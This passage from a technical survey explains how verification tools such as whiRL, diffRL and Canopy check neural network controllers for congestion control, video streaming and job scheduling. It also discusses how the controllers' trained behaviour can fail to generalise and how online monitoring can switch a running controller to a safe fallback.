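Algorithm 2 instead varies the input to find how heavy packet loss must be before Aurora is certain to slow down. Delays stay short, and the user chooses an upper limit *P* for the sending ratio. Each query checks whether the output can be zero or positive when all ten sending ratios lie between a lower limit and *P*. The algorithm raises the lower limit after a SAT answer, reduces it after an UNSAT answer, and stops once it has found the threshold to within 1.

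Suppose that *P* is 10 and that the answer is SAT for ratios from 2 to 10 and from 6 to 10, but UNSAT from 8 to 10. Aurora then always slows down if it loses between 87.5% and 90% of packets throughout its history, but it holds or raises its rate after some history that includes lighter losses. One more query, for ratios from 7 to 10, would complete the search.

Amir and colleagues call both thresholds invariants, though for Aurora they are simpler than the term suggests. Every Aurora state is an initial state, so there are no unreachable states to exclude. Each threshold describes a single decision and holds in every state, so it holds at every step of every run.

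### Equal rewards, different policies

Amir and colleagues then trained several Aurora networks on the same data until each earned about the same average reward as the original. They applied Algorithm 2 and found that the networks responded to different features of the loss history.

Some networks failed to slow down only when the loss had varied enough that the highest sending ratio in the history was at least twice the lowest. For others, the failures depended on the absolute level of loss. Each of these networks always slowed down if all sending ratios lay between 1 and some value *M*, but did not always do so if the ratios could slightly exceed *M*.

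A network of the second kind with *M* = 4 slows down if the sending ratio fluctuates between 1.5 and 3.5, while one that is sensitive to variation may not. If the ratio stays at 6, meaning that five in six packets are lost, the network sensitive to variation slows down and the *M* = 4 network may not. The training reward gives a designer no reason to prefer either. Amir and colleagues conclude that policies with equal reward in training may generalise very differently, though they do not say how many networks they trained or how many fell into each group. Amir, Maayan and colleagues later made generalisation their main subject in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024).

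The finding also bears on the conflict over whether Aurora eventually increases its sending rate. A range of sending ratios from 1 to *M* includes a history with no loss. Taken literally, a network that always slows down within this range also slows down under excellent conditions, which is the behaviour in whiRL's counterexample. If the group's networks differed this much despite similar rewards, the two papers could have reached opposite results because they examined different networks.

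### Leaving inputs out

whiRL 2.0 can also test whether a property depends on particular inputs. The user marks some inputs as possibly irrelevant, and the tool lets them take any value in their range. This input abstraction is an over-approximation, and if it yields a spurious counterexample, whiRL 2.0 goes back to the original query. If a property of Aurora still held with the five oldest sets of statistics left open, for instance, an engineer would know that it depends at most on the five most recent ones.

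The most informative use of abstraction was on DeepRM. Amir and colleagues studied a version with a queue of five jobs and filled it with identical jobs, either all small or all large. They did not fix the twenty inputs that describe processor and memory use, so one query covered every level of use from idle to full. Within a few seconds, they proved that the network always assigns a higher probability to scheduling job 2 than to waiting.

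DeepRM therefore never ranks waiting first with such a queue. When the cluster is full and it should wait, it always tries to start a job instead. whiRL had found individual counterexamples of this kind, and Amir and colleagues showed that the error occurs with every such queue. They attribute it to a learned bias towards job 2. The proof does not establish that job 2 is always the first choice, because another job might have an even higher probability.

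The same proof covers a half-used cluster with five small jobs, a case where Verily reported a violation in 2019. The original DeepRM's queue holds ten jobs, so the two results may concern different networks.

The proof also changes how to interpret DeepRM's success on one requirement. When the cluster is idle and the queue contains small jobs, the controller correctly starts one. But it would also try to start a job if the cluster were full, so its correct choice is not evidence that it has learned to check for free capacity.

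## What the results cover and how later research extends them

A proof about a neural network applies to one set of weights under the conditions stated in the query. The networks that Katz's group verified differ from the published systems, and the conditions in their queries cover only some of the situations a controller can encounter.

### The networks and the rules around them

Besides replacing Aurora's activation functions, Eliyahu and colleagues changed how Pensieve and DeepRM choose their actions. The original networks output a probability for each action. Since whiRL handles only deterministic controllers, the group trained variants that always take the highest-rated action. In theory this need not hurt performance, because the decision problems that reinforcement learning assumes always have a deterministic optimal policy. But trained controllers are rarely optimal, and some randomness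 can keep them from repeating a poor choice. If Pensieve rates the lowest video quality only slightly above the next one, a deterministic version may choose it for a whole video, while a version that samples from the probabilities will soon pick another quality.

According to Zangooei and colleagues, most controllers in this field run deterministically once deployed, even if they made random choices in training. Eliyahu and colleagues cite Aurora as an example of a deterministic controller, but Zangooei and colleagues describe its output as the mean of a normal distribution from which the sender draws the actual rate change. If so, an output of exactly 0, which whiRL found under heavy loss, makes the sender equally likely to speed up or slow down.

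whiRL also examined the networks without the hand-written rules that surround some of them in practice. Engineers who can state such rules precisely could add them to the transition relation and verify the whole system, but Eliyahu and colleagues left this to future work. They stress that their counterexamples do not show that the three systems are beyond repair. More training, better data or an extra rule might satisfy every requirement.

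### The conditions in the queries

The thresholds for "excellent conditions" are narrow. The requirement does not cover states with measurable loss in any of the ten periods or an average delay more than 1% above the minimum. On a link with a minimum delay of 50 milliseconds, a result about excellent conditions does not apply when the average delay is 51 milliseconds.

The condition for heavy loss is broader, since the sending ratios can be 2 or higher. But it includes the same limits on delay, so it does not cover a link with a large buffer, where packets wait in a long queue before the network drops any.

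The model of the environment shifts the history of statistics but includes no link capacity, queue or competing traffic, so the new statistics can take any permitted value, whatever the sender has just done. Some counterexamples may therefore be unrealistic, but the one in which Aurora keeps slowing down under excellent conditions is easy to believe, because a sender that slows down on an uncongested link will normally continue to see short delays and no loss.

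### Designing controllers for verification

Eliyahu and colleagues drew two recommendations for designers from these case studies. The first is to avoid inputs that depend on one another. Pensieve's throughputs and download times are linked, for example, so the group had to fix one of the two in its queries, which therefore covered fewer situations. The second is to choose activation functions that many verifiers support, such as ReLU.

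The whiRL tool could not verify recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one decision to the next. Eliyahu and colleagues expected the tool to benefit as verifiers improved, because its verifier can be replaced.

### Does whiRL check only single points?

Zangooei and colleagues object that whiRL and similar tools can only check "point properties", in which the state and the action are "fixed to concrete constants". Each check therefore covers very little of what a controller may encounter, and someone has to decide which points to check.

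This description is inaccurate for Aurora. The heavy-loss query lets all thirty inputs vary, ten of them over a wide range. The query for excellent conditions is closer to a single point, since ten inputs equal 1 and the other twenty vary within intervals 0.01 or 0.02 wide, but it still covers infinitely many states. The DeepRM proof by Amir and colleagues covers every level of processor and memory use and fixes only the queue.

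The objection applies better to Pensieve. The whiRL 2.0 proof covers 111 download times, and for each one only the number of remaining chunks varies, so the proof covers 111 line segments in a 25-dimensional space.

Part of the objection applies to all three controllers. The group's requirements prescribe an action, so they work only where an engineer knows the right action, such as on a perfect link or in a full cluster. In supervised learning, labelled examples give the right answer for many ordinary cases too, but reinforcement learning has no such labels. An engineer may not know whether Aurora should speed up or slow down at 5% loss, but can still require that it not send faster at 6% than at 5%. Zangooei and colleagues built their tool, diffRL, around such comparisons.

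### Comparing two decisions

A diffRL requirement has the form

∀ *x* ∈ *X*, *l* ≤ *s* ≤ *u* : *f*(π(*x*), π(*x* + *s*)) ≤ *d*

Here *X* is a region of states, *s* is a small change to the state between limits *l* and *u*, and π is the controller. The function *f* compares the two actions, and *d* is the tolerance. For a robustness requirement, every input may change slightly and *f* measures how much the actions differ. For a monotonicity requirement, selected inputs change in one direction and *f* measures how far the action moves the wrong way.

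Like whiRL, diffRL places copies of the network side by side. In whiRL, the second copy receives the state that follows the first, while in diffRL it receives the same state with a small change. Pensieve poses a difficulty because its action is whichever of six outputs is highest, and verifiers work best when they know in advance which output that will be. diffRL therefore lists every forbidden pair of actions and generates one query for each:

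∃ *x*, *s* : the first copy rates action *i* highest ∧ the second copy rates action *j* highest

If all of these queries are UNSAT, the requirement holds throughout the region. Any SAT answer gives a counterexample. The split is exact, and it stays manageable because these controllers have few actions.

For Pensieve, Zangooei and colleagues required that higher throughput or a fuller buffer not lower the video quality, and that small measurement errors not change it much. Inputs could change by at most 0.01. For throughput, only drops of three or more quality levels are forbidden, which gives six pairs of levels to query. A fall from 4,300 to 1,200 kilobits per second is a violation, but a fall to 1,850 is not, so a controller can pass and still lower the quality by two levels when throughput rises.

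They trained two versions of Pensieve, with 103,174 and 27,142 parameters, and limited each query to ten minutes. Marabou could not process either version because the first layer handles each group of inputs separately, so they used αβ-CROWN and Gurobi, a general-purpose optimisation program. When each input was limited to the middle 60% or 80% of its range, the two programs settled most queries. Over the full range, many more queries timed out.

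The two versions earned nearly the same reward throughout training, but the smaller one left about 45% fewer queries unresolved. A smaller network may therefore be much easier to verify while performing almost as well. Using more than one verifier also helped, because about 60% of the resolved queries for the larger network, and about 35% for the smaller one, were ones that only one of the two verifiers could resolve.

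In the larger network, violations of the throughput requirement became less common as training went on, but a few remained at the end. Some queries that had been safe became unsafe. Eliyahu and colleagues had seen no such reversals in their training runs, where Aurora met the same requirements from the first episode to the last. If reversals can happen, designers who use verification as an acceptance test need to repeat it after any further training.

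Zangooei and colleagues also tested CMARS, which divides radio capacity among services on a mobile network. In one counterexample, changing the inputs by no more than 0.001 raised an allocation from 3 units to 29 in a model with 30 possible levels. Marabou could process these networks, but no verifier was best on all of them. Gurobi settled every query about the shallower networks, but Marabou found up to 30% more violations than Gurobi on one of the deeper networks.

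### diffRL's results on Aurora

Unlike the group's Aurora network, the one in this study has three layers of 128 neurons and observes three past decisions instead of ten, which reduces the inputs from thirty to nine. Zangooei and colleagues chose the shorter history because Aurora's designers had found that even two past decisions worked about as well as ten.

They checked whether a small improvement in the share of packets acknowledged, or a small fall in latency, could make Aurora lower its sending rate instead of raising it. They also checked whether small errors in all inputs could turn an increase into a decrease or the reverse. Because they treat Aurora's actions as random, they count a switch from increase to decrease only if the mean action moves from at least 0.25 to at most −0.25. With a standard deviation of 0.5, their formula gives at least a 48% chance that the first action is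 an increase and the second a decrease, though they put it at about 40%.

When each input was limited to 70% of its range, all three verifiers proved all three requirements. With the full range, Gurobi found a violation of each requirement, and Marabou and αβ-CROWN timed out.

The 70% result covers 70% of each of nine input ranges, which is only about 4% (0.7⁹) of the whole region by volume. If Zangooei and colleagues trimmed Aurora's ranges equally at both ends, as they did Pensieve's, the proofs also leave out links with no loss and minimal delay, because those values lie at the edge of the ranges. The whiRL analysis showed that Aurora can keep slowing down under these same conditions.

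diffRL's proofs hold however the controller arrived at a state, but they concern one decision and not its consequences. Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge that a controller which always takes the same action would satisfy such requirements. A sender that slowed down at every step would pass all three Aurora checks, since its direction never reverses, whereas whiRL's liveness query would detect the failure. Designers therefore have reason to use both kinds of check.

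### Verification during training

Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, object that existing methods, including whiRL, give a yes or no answer about a finished controller. This is of limited help to a designer whose controller has failed, because the designer has to train a new one, which may fail as well. *C3* proposes using the verifier during training and rewarding the controller for coming closer to a requirement. The framework is now called Canopy, and the paper *Canopy* calls the approach "property-driven".

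Yang and colleagues applied it to Orca, a learned controller that works on top of CUBIC. CUBIC sets a congestion window, the amount of data a sender may have in transit, and Orca's neural network multiplies it by 2²ᵃ, where *a* lies between −1 and 1. The network can shrink the window to a quarter of its size or enlarge it fourfold. The main requirement is that the window must not grow if recent queueing delays have all been in the top quarter of their range, and must not shrink if they have all been in the bottom quarter.

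At each training step, the verifier takes a whole range of delays and calculates an interval that is certain to contain every resulting change in the window. It then measures how much of this interval the requirement allows. Suppose that the window must not shrink and that the interval runs from −2 to +6 packets. The allowed part is 6 out of 8, for a score of 0.75. Training maximises a weighted sum of the ordinary reward *R* and the verifier's score:

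(1 − λ)*R* + λ*R*ᵥ

A higher λ puts more weight on the requirement. Yang and colleagues obtained their best results with λ = 0.25.

They tested the controller on 22 patterns of changing link capacity, four of them recorded on real networks. It provably met the requirement for long delays at 50 to 66% of time steps, 2.2 to 3.6 times as often as Orca. It provably met the requirement for short delays at 62 to 71% of time steps, 1.8 to 6.5 times as often as Orca. On links with large buffers, its 95th-percentile delays were 29 to 78% lower than Orca's, but it used 7.5% less bandwidth where capacity also varied strongly. When the measured delays contained errors of up to 5%, the bandwidth use of a second controller, trained for robustness, fell by at most 2%, while Orca's fell by up to 18%. Training was slower, at 6.2 epochs per second instead of 29.6.

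These certificates are narrower than whiRL's proofs because only the delays vary, while the other inputs keep the values observed at that moment in the run. A missing certificate does not prove a violation, because the calculated interval may contain changes the controller would never make. The method also does not cover requirements on sequences of decisions, which would need a model of how the network responds.

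As Orca's ordinary reward rose in the training runs, its verifier score fell. This fits the suspicion of Eliyahu and colleagues that a controller can fail to learn some requirements from its reward function.

### Choosing among networks without a written requirement

The methods described so far all require someone to specify what the controller should do. The method in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023) requires only a region of inputs in which the controller has to work. Work on whiRL 2.0 had shown that Aurora networks with similar rewards can behave differently outside their training conditions, and the new method uses such differences to decide which networks to keep. It assumes that good decisions tend to be alike while bad ones are bad in different ways, which the group calls the Karenina hypothesis, after the opening of Tolstoy's novel.

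For two networks *N*₁ and *N*₂ and a region Ψ, the pairwise disagreement threshold is the smallest α for which

∀ *x* ∈ Ψ : *d*(*N*₁(*x*), *N*₂(*x*)) ≤ α

where *d* measures the distance between two outputs. The selection then proceeds as follows:

1. Train several networks that differ only in their random seed, and discard any that earn low rewards.
2. Find the threshold for every pair by binary search, asking the verifier each time whether the two outputs can differ by at least a given amount.
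3. Average each network's thresholds to obtain its disagreement score.
4. Remove the 25% of networks with the highest scores, recalculate, and repeat until the remaining scores are nearly equal or a set number of rounds is over.

Each query joins two networks that receive the same input, whereas diffRL joins two copies of one network that receive different inputs. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of networks. Sixteen networks make 120 pairs, and each pair needs several queries.

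Amir and colleagues tried the method on Cartpole, a standard exercise in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. They trained 16 networks on a platform that extended 2.4 units on either side of the centre, then compared them over positions up to 10 units away. After seven rounds, three networks remained. In 20,000 simulated runs on a longer, shifted platform, only five of the 16 did well, including all three that the method selected. The chance of picking three of those five at random is less than 2%.

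For Aurora, the group used its usual thirty inputs and again compared networks that had earned high rewards in training. It reports that the selected controllers did better than the rest in conditions outside the training range, and that verification picked networks more reliably than gradient-based methods. The 2024 follow-up by Amir and colleagues extends the evaluation beyond reinforcement learning.

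Agreement among the networks is only indirect evidence that their decisions are good. The networks differ only in their random seed, so a fault in their shared training data or reward function could lead them all to the same mistake. If Aurora's reward for using spare capacity is too small, for instance, the networks might agree closely on sending too slowly. A whiRL query could expose that error because it checks the controller against an engineer's requirement rather than against other networks.

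### Monitoring a controller in use

In 2020, Schapira, Noga Rotman and Aviv Tamar also proposed online safety assurance, a safeguard that operates after deployment. It monitors a running controller for signs that its decisions are no longer reliable and switches to a safe fallback policy when it detects them.

Eliyahu and colleagues regard monitoring as a complement to verification. Unlike verification, monitoring does not require a list of dangerous situations in advance, but a monitor can react only once the controller is in one.
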